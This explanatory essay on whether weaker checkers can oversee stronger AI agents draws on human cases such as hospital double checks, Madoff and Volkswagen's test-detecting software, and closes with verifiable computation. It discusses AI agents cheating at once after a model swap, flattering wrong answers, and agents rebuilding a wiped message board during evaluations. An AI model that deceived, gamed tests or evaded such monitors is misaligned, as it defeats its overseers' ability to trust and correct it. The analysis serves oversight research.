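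Companies that run AI agents can monitor every action automatically, which resembles third-party reporting, and have people review a small sample, which resembles an audit. Like an audit, the review protects the company only while nearly all the agents behave well. Cheating among taxpayers usually spreads slowly enough for a tax authority to notice and hire more auditors. But if a company replaced the model behind its agents with one that had a worse disposition, all the agents could start cheating on the same day.

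### Two nurses and one medicine

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. Both nurses want the check to succeed, so the two-person rule should work well here.

In an independent check, the second nurse compares the medicine with the prescription and works out the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the second nurse confirms the drug or dose after the first nurse has mentioned it. Priming makes the second nurse more likely to repeat the first nurse's error, because people tend to see the number they expect.

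Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed thirteen studies of double checking. Only three were of good quality. One linked double checks to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the thirteen measured harm to patients, and only three explained whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones. Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, replied that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. Both positions are reasonable, since weak studies can't show that a practice is useless.

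Better evidence has come since. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), an article calling for an end to mandatory double checks, describes a study in which trained observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney. The hospital's policy required an independent second check for 3,563 of the doses the observers saw, but nurses did one for only 36, or 1 percent. For 3,296 doses they did a primed check, in which the first nurse shares information that could influence the second. For the other 231 they did an incomplete check or none.

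The double checks made no detectable difference. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 71 per 100 without. These rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. The comparison group was small, so the study can't rule out a modest benefit. For medicines where nurses could choose, those who asked for a second check made 29 errors per 100 doses, against 37 for those who didn't. Perhaps nurses asked when they felt unsure, and colleagues check more carefully when someone has a real question.

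The hospital's paperwork would not show any of this, because a primed check and an independent one leave the same two signatures. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip or shorten the procedure, warns that a documented check may not have been independent. Even a check that covers the right step can miss the mistake. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were still correctable when the nurses double-checked, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had checked the faulty step together and missed the error.

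To find out whether real independence would help, Westbrook's group ran a randomized trial with 82 nurses, who gave medicines in a simulation with planted errors. A nurse working alone caught 66.3 percent of the errors, while two nurses checking independently caught 77.7 percent. If each had been as careful as when working alone, and their misses had been unrelated, the pair would have caught

1 − 0.337² ≈ 0.89,

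or 89 percent. The second nurse therefore provided only about half the gain that the arithmetic promises, at a cost of about five extra minutes for each set of medicines.

The gain came from experienced nurses, who caught 63.2 percent of errors alone and 82.5 percent with an independent check. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73.0 percent alone and 67.0 percent with an independent check, a difference that could be due to chance. They did noticeably worse as the first of two checkers than when nobody would check after them. Psychologists call this social loafing, a tendency to make less effort on shared work. Westbrook emphasizes it in her article, and it explains much of the shortfall, but the two nurses together still caught more errors than one.

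She also reports that a children's intensive care unit in the United States dropped its mandatory double checks for high-risk medicines. Errors, lengths of stay and deaths in hospital did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 children. This is close to a direct test of whether safety depended on the double checks, and in that unit it apparently didn't. However, a before-and-after comparison can miss a small effect, especially on something as rare as a death.

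So a check can be compulsory for decades among conscientious professionals and still contribute very little. The closest equivalent for AI is a primed check in which a person approves an agent's action after reading the agent's own summary. A company could collect thousands of such approvals without learning much about what its agents were doing.

### When more checking makes things worse

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that extra guards could make the plants less secure. One danger is a shared cause of failure, since each new guard might help attackers from inside. Sagan and Matthew Bunn later described such a betrayal in their history of insider threats, the killing of Indira Gandhi by her own bodyguards. Another danger is shirking, since a guard who knows that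 nine others are watching may watch less carefully. The third is overconfidence, since managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* involved two of these dangers. Pairs of rubber rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather would stiffen the rings. Their managers recommended launching anyway, arguing in part that the second ring would seal if the first did not. But the second ring was just as cold. A joint leaked, and all seven astronauts died. Having a backup made the managers more willing to launch in conditions that could make both rings fail.

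Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the strength of the shirking effect matters a great deal. In Sagan's illustration, one guard working alone is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compared this with cases where each additional guard lowers the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if their failures are otherwise independent.

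| Guards | Each extra guard costs the others 15 points | Each costs them 15 percent of what they had | Each costs them 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A force of six guards is useless on Sagan's numbers and excellent on either of the other two sets. Bunn finds the collapse to zero implausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think those forces are useless. He adds that having more guards can make each one more effective. Some guards at American plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. A bigger force might stand and fight, and it would have enough people to apply a two-person rule to its own members.

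Bunn notes that Sagan offered a warning and never recommended against hiring guards. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including shared causes. But a simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, so it can't establish how much real guards shirk. Bunn wanted plants to measure this in mock attacks. An AI company could do the same with its reviewers by inserting harmful actions among those they review and counting how many they catch as it adds reviewers.

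Checks might also damage character, if people who feel distrusted stop making an effort. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this on pairs of students. One student, the agent, had 120 points and could transfer any number of them to the other, the principal, who received double the amount. The principal first chose whether to require a minimum transfer. The size of this minimum varied between versions of the experiment.

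| Minimum the principal could require | Average transfer when free | Average transfer when controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 12 |
| 10 | 23 | 18 |
| 20 | 17 | 25 |

A principal who set a minimum of 5 points got about half as much as one who set no minimum. A minimum of 20 got the principal more than no minimum did, because the extra points it forced selfish agents to give outweighed what the others held back. Most agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

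In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010) ran three replications of the versions with the two lower minimums, with 364 subjects in all. Their results mostly conflicted with the original ones, and the hidden costs they found were generally small. How control is imposed also seems to matter. In the original experiment, agents gave more when the rules fixed the minimum than when the principal chose it, and in a later experiment the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum applied to both parties.

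People resent being distrusted, which favors permanent checks that apply to everyone. If a bank audits every employee, nobody is singled out, but an audit prompted by a manager's suspicion is an accusation. An AI model trained on human writing might imitate this resentment, but we can't learn from experiments with students whether it would, or whether its work would suffer.

### The two-person cockpit

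On March 24, 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Airlines had reinforced their cockpit doors after September 11 to keep hijackers out. On this flight, the reinforced door stopped the captain from getting back in, so it disabled another safeguard, the presence of a second pilot.

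Within days, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit at all times. In practice, a flight attendant went in whenever a pilot came out. American airlines already did this. Many European airlines, including Germanwings' parent company Lufthansa, adopted the rule at once.

In 2016 EASA changed its advice and let each airline decide after assessing its own risks. The Lufthansa group dropped the rule the following year, saying its review had found no gain in safety. Pilots' unions had opposed the rule from early on. Each time crew members changed places, the cockpit door stayed open longer, which gave a hijacker a better opportunity. As Sagan would have predicted, the rule also gave many more people a reason to be alone with a pilot at the controls, and any of them could have been dangerous.

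A flight attendant is also a weak check on a pilot. The Air Force's two-person rule requires people who can recognize an incorrect step, and few attendants know enough about flying to do that. An attendant in the cockpit could have let the Germanwings captain back in, unless Lubitz had used force to stop them, but such emergencies are very rare.

Nobody can measure whether the airlines were right, because pilots crash airliners on purpose so rarely that several years without such a crash would be likely with or without the rule. European regulators turned to other measures, including psychological assessments before an airline hires a pilot and support programs for pilots in difficulty. These mostly address the pilot's condition, which corresponds to disposition in the terms used for AI.

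The episode counts against the belief that checks on trusted people last forever, but it doesn't support the idea that trust makes checks unnecessary. No airline argued that pilots had earned the right to be alone. Airlines dropped the rule because they thought it did too little good to justify the risks it added. Pilots still fly in pairs, and airlines still test them regularly.

### The person nobody has to countersign

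The two officers who turn their keys in a missile control center confirm that the launch order is genuine, but they have no say in whether it is wise. The order comes from the president, who under current American procedure can order the use of nuclear weapons without the agreement of Congress, the secretary of defense or anyone else. The president may consult advisers but does not have to. The president confirms their identity by reading a code from a card, and military officers then send the order to the crews.

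Supporters of the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike argue that a president who learned of incoming missiles might have only minutes to respond. They also want an elected civilian to control the weapons, because a general with a veto would hold some of that power without having won an election. Harry Truman reserved the decision for himself in August 1945, after the bombing of Nagasaki. Neither reason requires letting one person start a nuclear war when no attack is under way. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have proposed that before any first use, the secretary of defense must certify that the order is authentic and the attorney general must certify that it is legal. Some members of Congress would forbid a first strike without a declaration of war. None of these proposals has become law.

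In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Senior officers say they would refuse an illegal order, as John Hyten, then the general in charge of American nuclear forces, said publicly in 2017. But this protection depends on the character and legal judgment of officers whom the president can replace.

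Trusted people generally remain under checks, but there is an exception where one person can do the most damage. Elections and impeachment constrain presidents, but they take months or years, so safety in a ten-minute decision depends almost entirely on whom the voters chose. Presidents have this exception because they may need to act quickly, not because they are unusually trusted, and AI systems could be given similar exceptions for the same reason. An AI agent that defends a power grid may have to act within seconds, and its operator may decide that the agent cannot wait for a second approval.

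### Whether checks can replace character

Parking in New York allows an unusually clean comparison of checks and character. Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations could ignore the city's parking fines because they had immunity. The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that Kuwait's diplomats each left about 250 tickets unpaid per year, while those from Denmark, Norway and Sweden left none. The city then gained the power to take away the diplomatic plates of people who didn't pay, and unpaid tickets fell by about 98 percent.

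Character made an enormous difference to the diplomats' behavior while they had immunity, but very little once the city could punish them. For minor offenses that are easy to see, a check can produce almost all of the compliance, as third-party reporting does for wages. But the check still relies on the character or opposing interests of whoever operates it. The people who wrote the tickets and took the plates worked for the city, had no immunity and gained nothing by letting a diplomat off. If the diplomats had run the parking department, the city's new power to punish them would probably have changed little in the countries' records.

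Good character in one setting doesn't guarantee it in another. Danish diplomats paid their parking fines when nothing forced them to, but Danish taxpayers failed to declare much of the income that only they could report. The diplomats are a small and select group, and far more money is at stake in tax than in a parking fine. A developer who sees an AI system behave well in thousands of low-stakes tasks should be cautious about how it would behave when it had more to gain.

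Evidence from human institutions supports keeping checks alongside good character. It gives much less support to using checks in place of good character, except where violations are easy to see and someone with different interests is watching. Audits work when few people cheat, and a second nurse helps if she actually looks. In none of these cases did an institution stay safe when most of its members, including the checkers, wanted to break the rules. A company that expected its safeguards to contain many AI agents with bad character, using other copies of the same model as reviewers, would be relying on something that human institutions have not shown to be possible.

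## When the people checked know more than their checkers

The people who ticketed New York's diplomats needed no special knowledge to spot a badly parked car. Other checkers do need special knowledge, and some have less of it than the people they check. Members of Parliament question central bankers about interest rates, and officials certify aircraft that the manufacturer's engineers understand far better. If checks can work despite gaps like these, the objection from the capability gap is weaker. How much weaker depends on the kind of gap and how the checkers coped with it.

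### Judging central bankers by a number

Central banks are probably the best example of experts being checked by people who know less than they do. Rost explains that governments handed monetary policy to independent experts because politicians are always tempted to stimulate the economy now and worry about inflation later. Legislators therefore can't safely take the work back. They rely on testimony, some say over who gets the top jobs, published minutes, and press conferences. Rost cites Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, who thinks such delegation is legitimate only if the mandate is clear and limited.

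The British government gives the Bank of England a target of 2 percent inflation. If inflation is more than one percentage point off, the governor has to explain why in a public letter. In October 2022, inflation reached 11.1 percent. Members of Parliament could see that the Bank had missed its target without knowing any economics, and the Bank couldn't disguise it, because a separate body, the Office for National Statistics, measures inflation.

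They couldn't easily tell how much of it was the Bank's fault, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices and other forecasters had made similar mistakes. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the American central bank, to review its forecasting. He reported in 2024 that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate in recent years, as other forecasters' had, and that some of its software was out of date. The Bank began changing how it makes and presents its forecasts, and the governor kept his job.

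Checking the Bank against a published target reveals its mistakes late. A change in interest rates takes a year or two to have most of its effect on prices, so by the time legislators see a mistake, they can't prevent the inflation it causes. They can accept this because a country can recover from several bad years of inflation.

### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

An aircraft regulator can't wait for results in the same way. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets some Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, do much of the certification work on its behalf. They know the designs, and the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part itself.

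Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS to the 737 MAX, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established certification process. But the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an existing model, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

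Some of the people who knew more than the FAA were its representatives at Boeing. According to Business Jet Traveler, congressional investigators found that one of them raised concerns inside the company in 2016, including about MCAS activating repeatedly, but did not pass them on to the FAA. Boeing did not change the design enough to address them. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond to this kind of fault within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, and Boeing did not tell the FAA.

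The first crash, in October 2018, killed 189 people. It gave the FAA a result to judge that everyone could see, but the agency still did not act in time to prevent a second crash. Its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months after the first and killed 157 people. Regulators grounded the MAX only after that, and it stayed grounded for 20 months.

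Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act at the end of 2020. Manufacturers now have to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and the FAA approves the individual employees who act on its behalf. The act also legally protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but the inspector general was not sure the agency could identify the next serious risk in the work it delegated to Boeing. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held the panel in place.

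### The phone call nobody made about Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. He claimed to earn steady profits by trading shares and options. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, received six substantive complaints about him between 1992 and 2008, as its inspector general reported in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009). The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations but did not uncover the fraud.

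One complainant submitted versions of his complaint about Madoff in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs. Others pointed out that no options market was big enough for the trades Madoff claimed to make.

The SEC examiners who inspected Bernard Madoff's firm knew less about trading than he did. In the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), outside consultants who reviewed the examinations concluded that the examiners did not understand how Madoff executed and settled his supposed trades. When something puzzled them, they usually asked Madoff and accepted his answers, even implausible ones. They concentrated on whether he was trading ahead of his customers' orders, an offense that requires real trades.

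The SEC didn't need to understand Madoff's strategy to catch him. The Depository Trust Company (DTC) keeps records of the shares that brokers hold. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reported that one investor's statement from January 2005 listed $2.5 billion in shares of large American companies, while DTC's records showed that Madoff held less than $18 million of those shares for all his clients. After the scheme collapsed, an SEC lawyer confirmed the fraud within a few days by phoning DTC.

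The SEC came close to checking Madoff's trades with an independent source several times. In 1992, its examiners asked for DTC's records but got them from Madoff himself. In the 2004 examination, staff drafted a letter asking another independent body for trading data but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review. In 2005, a bank that Madoff said cleared his trades replied that his account showed no recent transactions, but nobody followed up. In 2006, Madoff gave investigators his DTC account number and expected to be caught, but the SEC didn't check his trades. He later told the inspector general's office, "I thought it was the end, game over," according to ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*.

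Kotz found no evidence of corruption, but he did find that several private firms with no power to demand documents had looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest. They had their own money at stake, which may have made them more willing to believe that a famous financier was lying. The SEC's failed checks also made the fraud worse. Madoff told hesitant investors that the agency had examined him, which reassured some of them.

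The scheme ended in December 2008, during the financial crisis, when clients asked for more money back than Madoff had and he confessed. The SEC has since begun routinely verifying clients' assets during its examinations, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Office of Compliance Inspections and Examinations (OCIE)*. Many investment advisers who hold their clients' assets now face a surprise examination by an independent accountant each year. Congress also created a program that pays whistleblowers. Accounting Today's *SEC tip line was meant to stop another Madoff* reports that the program had by then brought in about 60,000 tips and paid more than $1.3 billion in awards, but also describes complaints that the program often ignores its own rules.

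### A car that recognized its test

Madoff had to lie to his examiners in person, while Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to deceive theirs. American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognized this test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, and ran the full pollution controls only during it. On the road, the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog.

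The cars kept passing regulators' tests. The problem came to light because the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted evidence that diesel cars sold in the United States were cleaner than those in Europe. It paid for a small study in which engineers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In their 2014 report, one Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens passed the standard laboratory test when California's regulator ran it, so the equipment and the individual cars were not to blame.

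For more than a year, Volkswagen offered technical excuses and a recall that did not fix the problem. California's regulator kept testing, and the authorities refused to approve the next year's diesel models without an explanation. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee told California officials about the software, against his superiors' instructions. The company admitted using it in September. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

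After the admission, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added tests that it did not describe to manufacturers in advance. The European Union, which had already been planning road tests, made them compulsory for new models from 2017. American regulators had seen this kind of cheating before. In 1998, makers of truck engines paid about $1 billion to settle claims that their engines ran cleaner in tests than on the highway. West Virginia University developed some of its expertise in portable emissions measurement after that settlement. The EPA then began testing trucks on the road but continued to test passenger cars only in the laboratory.

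### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for legislators to oversee officials who know more than they do. In a police patrol, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work to look for problems. With a fire alarm, they give citizens and interest groups the information and legal means to complain, and step in when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued, against critics who thought Congress had neglected oversight, that its members mostly preferred fire alarms because on patrol they would spend much of their time examining conduct that nobody objects to.

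Fire alarms suit a checker with little expertise, because other people do most of the detecting. They exposed far more of the frauds in ACFE's data than internal audits did. But warnings about Madoff came in for 16 years, and each one reached people who couldn't judge it or didn't try. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) argues that warnings from an official's rivals can be very informative, but only if the people who hear them can verify them with almost no effort. The SEC could have verified the complaints about Madoff with one phone call, but it didn't make the call.

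People who raise the alarm may report only the errors that hurt them. Cameron and Gordon observe that students complain to a professor about grades that are too low but never about grades that are too high. Similarly, if a legislature heard only from people whose applications an agency had refused, it would not learn about applications the agency had wrongly approved. People can also raise the alarm too often. An appeals judge who dissents can alert the Supreme Court to a ruling that departs from the Court's doctrine, but if she dissents over every small deviation, the justices may stop paying attention.

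Some harms prompt no complaints until it is too late. Airline pilots couldn't complain about MCAS before the first crash because most of them didn't know it existed. Drivers of Volkswagen's diesels had no reason to complain, since the cars ran well and other people breathed the exhaust. Routine inspections with the right equipment or information could have found both problems, but inspectors looked where the manufacturers expected them to.

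Scholars have long disagreed about how much such checks achieve. Lupia and McCubbins's *Learning from Oversight* (1994) describes two camps. One expects experts to mislead legislators systematically, so that delegating power to them means giving it away. The other thinks oversight is enough to prevent this. The cases here fit neither camp well. Experts at Boeing and Volkswagen misled their overseers, and so did Madoff, for 16 years or more. But people with far less expertise could have caught Madoff at any time, and outsiders caught Volkswagen.

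### What each tool presupposes

Less expert checkers had five main tools in these cases. Each works only under certain conditions.

| Tool | How it fared | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Judging outcomes | Inflation figures exposed the Bank of England's miss; road tests exposed Volkswagen | Harm becomes visible in time, someone independent measures it, and checkers can tell who caused it |
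| Hiring rival experts | Engineers in West Virginia measured the cars; Bernanke reviewed the forecasts | Equally skilled experts exist, can get the evidence and don't depend on the party they judge |
| Hearing complaints and whistleblowers | A Volkswagen employee spoke out; the SEC mishandled six complaints about Madoff | Outsiders notice the harm or insiders defect, and the listener can verify what they say |
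| Imposing liability | Volkswagen paid more than $30 billion; Madoff got 150 years in prison | Detection is likely, and the penalty matters to whoever decides |
| Narrowing discretion | The Bank has one main target; advisers who hold clients' assets face surprise examinations | Rule-makers know which powers are dangerous, and the work can go on without them |

Checkers need the least expertise when they judge outcomes, provided the evidence comes from a source the expert doesn't control. The Bank of England doesn't measure the inflation it is judged on, and Volkswagen's software couldn't control the test equipment in the trunk. But the SEC judged Madoff largely by documents he supplied. Before the MAX carried passengers, the FAA had no comparable source of evidence and relied on Boeing's account of how MCAS would behave.

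Rival experts can be cheap. The road study cost less than one of the engineers who wrote the cheating software would have earned in a year or two. But an expert who depends on the party being checked is not a rival. Two of the complaints about Madoff questioned whether his auditor was independent, and the SEC's examiners did not look into it. Boeing's authorized representatives had the expertise the FAA lacked, but they also had careers at Boeing. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the pay and promotion of anyone who challenges a decision about AI should not depend on that decision going ahead. They admire Toyota's rule that any worker may pull a cord to stop the production line without being punished. An engineer at Boeing with the same right might have used it in 2016.

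Liability prevents harm only if people expect to be caught. Suppose a company can gain $1 billion by cheating and sees a 1 in 10 chance of detection. The expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the penalty is more than $10 billion. A company worth $5 billion could not pay that much, so it might still profit by cheating. Volkswagen could pay, and it lost far more than it had saved on pollution equipment, but its engineers apparently thought the risk was small. Liability did at least compensate car owners afterward and give other manufacturers a reason to be careful.

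Narrowing an expert's discretion leaves the checker with less to understand. Hall and Miler (2008) describe research suggesting that legislators write more detailed laws when they doubt that an agency will stay faithful to their aims. But detailed rules cover only what their writers foresaw. Everyone followed the certification process for the 737 MAX, but the people who wrote it had not planned adequately for powerful new software in an old design. Rules that prevent one person from holding a dangerous combination of powers tend to stay effective longer. Madoff held his clients' assets, chose the trades and issued the statements. If an independent bank had held the assets and sent its own statements, his clients would have seen that the shares were missing.

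### What carries over to AI

These cases show that a checker doesn't have to know as much as the person being checked. Legislators with little training in economics oversee central banks tolerably well. One phone call from an SEC clerk could have exposed Bernard Madoff's fraud. Similarly, someone overseeing an AI system may be able to run its code, check an account balance or compare its report with another company's records without understanding how the system reached its decisions.

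The gaps in these cases were narrower than they look, though. The FAA's engineers could understand MCAS once they had the full information, just as regulators could understand Volkswagen's software and SEC staff could understand Madoff's accounts. They had lacked only enough information, time or suspicion. None of them faced reasoning that no human could follow, which is the case that worries Rost most. Central banking comes a little closer, because even leading economists can disagree about what caused a particular rise in prices. Legislators can judge the inflation figure but have trouble judging the explanation for it.

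In every case, some people knew about as much as the experts being checked. Engineers in West Virginia could measure exhaust as well as Volkswagen's, Bernanke had run a central bank, and the fund managers who avoided Madoff understood options at least as well as he claimed to. Officials with less expertise succeeded when they got help from people like these. The cases therefore show that a checker can have much less expertise than the party being checked if others in society have about as much. For a superintelligent AI system, the only equally skilled experts might be other AI systems, and someone would have to establish that they were really rivals.

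The cheats also had only a few advantages. Madoff knew finance and was good at seeming trustworthy, but he couldn't alter DTC's records. Volkswagen's engineers had set their software's response years before anyone drove the cars with measuring equipment, and it couldn't adapt once someone did. AI agents can respond to a new check while it is happening. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI wiped the message board its agents had been using and rebuilt the service behind it, but the agents built another board within days of evaluations restarting.

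None of these cases involves a gap in every relevant skill. A system that far exceeded people in finance, engineering, persuasion and hacking might falsify the outcome measure, win over the rival experts and discredit the whistleblowers. The tools would then fail together, as Rost expects checks to do under a radical gap. Human history has no good example that supports or contradicts this expectation. Also, an expert who fooled every checker would not appear in an official report, so we can't use these investigations to estimate how often the tools fail.

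Complaints may be a weaker check on AI even when the knowledge gap is modest. Users notice when an assistant refuses a request, but they are less likely to notice when it gives a pleasing but wrong answer. The company will therefore hear much more about mistaken refusals than about pleasing wrong answers, just as the professor hears more about grades that are too low than about grades that are too high.

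Outside records are among the easiest of these tools to copy. A company can compare a random sample of what an agent reports with logs that the agent can't change, ideally held by another firm. How well this works depends on how often the agent misreports. Madoff invented all his trades, so checking any one of them would have exposed him. If an agent falsifies 1 report in 100, a sample of 100 has a

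1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63 percent, chance of including at least one false report. If it falsifies 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 1 percent. Sampling would therefore catch an agent that cheats routinely but would probably miss one that cheats once, when the stakes are high. For acts where a single lapse could be a disaster, the company would do better to copy the rule on clients' assets and withhold the power to commit them.

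## Whether weaker checkers can check stronger AI systems

Some checks on AI systems get weaker as the system becomes more skilled than its checker, and others hardly change. Banks use both kinds of check. An auditor may miss a theft if the thief understands accounts better than she does, but that understanding won't help him open the vault if the bank never gave him the combination.

Reviewing work, monitoring behavior and judging arguments all depend heavily on relative skill, because the checker has to notice something the other party may have hidden. Relative skill matters much less for mathematical proof, physical limits and custody of keys, which only require the checker to follow a procedure or keep something out of reach. Rost similarly argues that a capability gap does the most damage to oversight that requires people to follow a system's reasoning, and less to oversight that lets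 them step in from outside.

| Check | What the checker has to do | What a more skilled system gains |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing work | Notice a flaw | It can hide flaws better |
| Monitoring | Recognize a warning sign | It can leave fewer signs |
| Judging arguments | Tell a sound argument from a persuasive one | It can make bad arguments more persuasive |
| Mathematical proof | Run a fixed procedure | Nothing, if the claim is the right one |
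| Physical limits | Keep power, machinery or connections out of reach | It may find a way around the limit |
| Custody of keys | Keep a secret and decide when to use it | It can't guess the secret, but it may steal it or talk the holder into using it |

A key of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a trillion every second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. Intelligence doesn't speed up guessing random numbers, but it does help with stealing the key. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its GPT-6 Astra model can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded partly by encrypting saved copies of the model and isolating it more strictly. Good encryption should resist such a system, but engineers write the software around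 it, and the model may be better than the engineers at finding mistakes in that software.

Someone also has to decide when to use a key. If an AI system asks for access to a power station and the key-holder grants it after reading the system's explanation, the protection the lock provides depends on how well she judged that explanation. A rule that the system never gets access avoids this problem, but it also prevents any good the system could have done there.

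### Checking a calculation without repeating it

The clearest case of a weak checker controlling a strong system comes from arithmetic. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check the product of two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. Suppose a powerful AI system claims that table C is the product of two such tables, A and B.

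The checker tosses a coin for each column to make a list r of 1,000 zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. That takes about three million multiplications. If C is correct, the two results always match.

For example, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system gives a C whose last number is 51 instead of 50. If the coins give r = (1, 1), then B times r is (11, 15), and A times that is (41, 93). C times r is (41, 94), so the checker catches the error. If the coins give (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43) and the checker misses the error, as it does whenever the second coin gives 0, which is half the time.

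No wrong answer can do better than this, whatever the size of the tables. Suppose C has an error in row 5, column 8. Hold every coin fixed except the eighth. Changing that coin from 0 to 1 changes the fifth number in the comparison by exactly the size of the error, so the two sides can't match in both cases. At least one result of the eighth toss exposes the error, and the chance of getting it is at least 1/2. If the checker repeats the trial 20 times with fresh coins, a wrong answer survives all of them with probability at most

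(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or less than one in a million. The 20 trials together take about 6 percent of the work of multiplying the tables.

This argument holds however clever the system is, and whether an error is a mistake or a lie. But the system must commit to C before the checker tosses the coins, because a system that could predict the tosses could design an error that passed every trial. The checker's computer must also work properly, so she shouldn't run the test on a machine the system controls.

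### Questioning a prover who may be lying

In the 1980s, computer scientists extended this idea from single calculations to conversations. A verifier with limited computing time questions a prover who has unlimited computing power and may be lying. The verifier chooses some of her questions at random. Such a conversation is an interactive proof if an honest prover can convince her of any true answer and no prover has more than a tiny chance of convincing her of a false one.

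The class of problems that she can settle this way is called IP. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that IP and PSPACE are the same class. It includes the question of whether the first player can force a win in certain complicated board games. Working out the answer might take longer than the age of the universe, and a written proof might be far too long to read, but the verifier can still get the right answer from a prover she doesn't trust.

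Lund and his colleagues had found the main technique, which works on problems like this one. A lock has 100 switches and opens when their settings satisfy a list of simple conditions. The prover claims to know how many of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations open it.

1. The verifier rewrites the conditions as a polynomial, an expression built from additions and multiplications, which equals 1 for a setting that opens the lock and 0 for any other.
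2. The prover describes how the total would depend on the first switch if that switch could take any number as its setting.
3. The verifier checks that the values for 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. She then picks a random number for the first switch, and the prover repeats the second step for the next switch.
4. After 100 rounds no switches are left, and the verifier calculates the last value herself.

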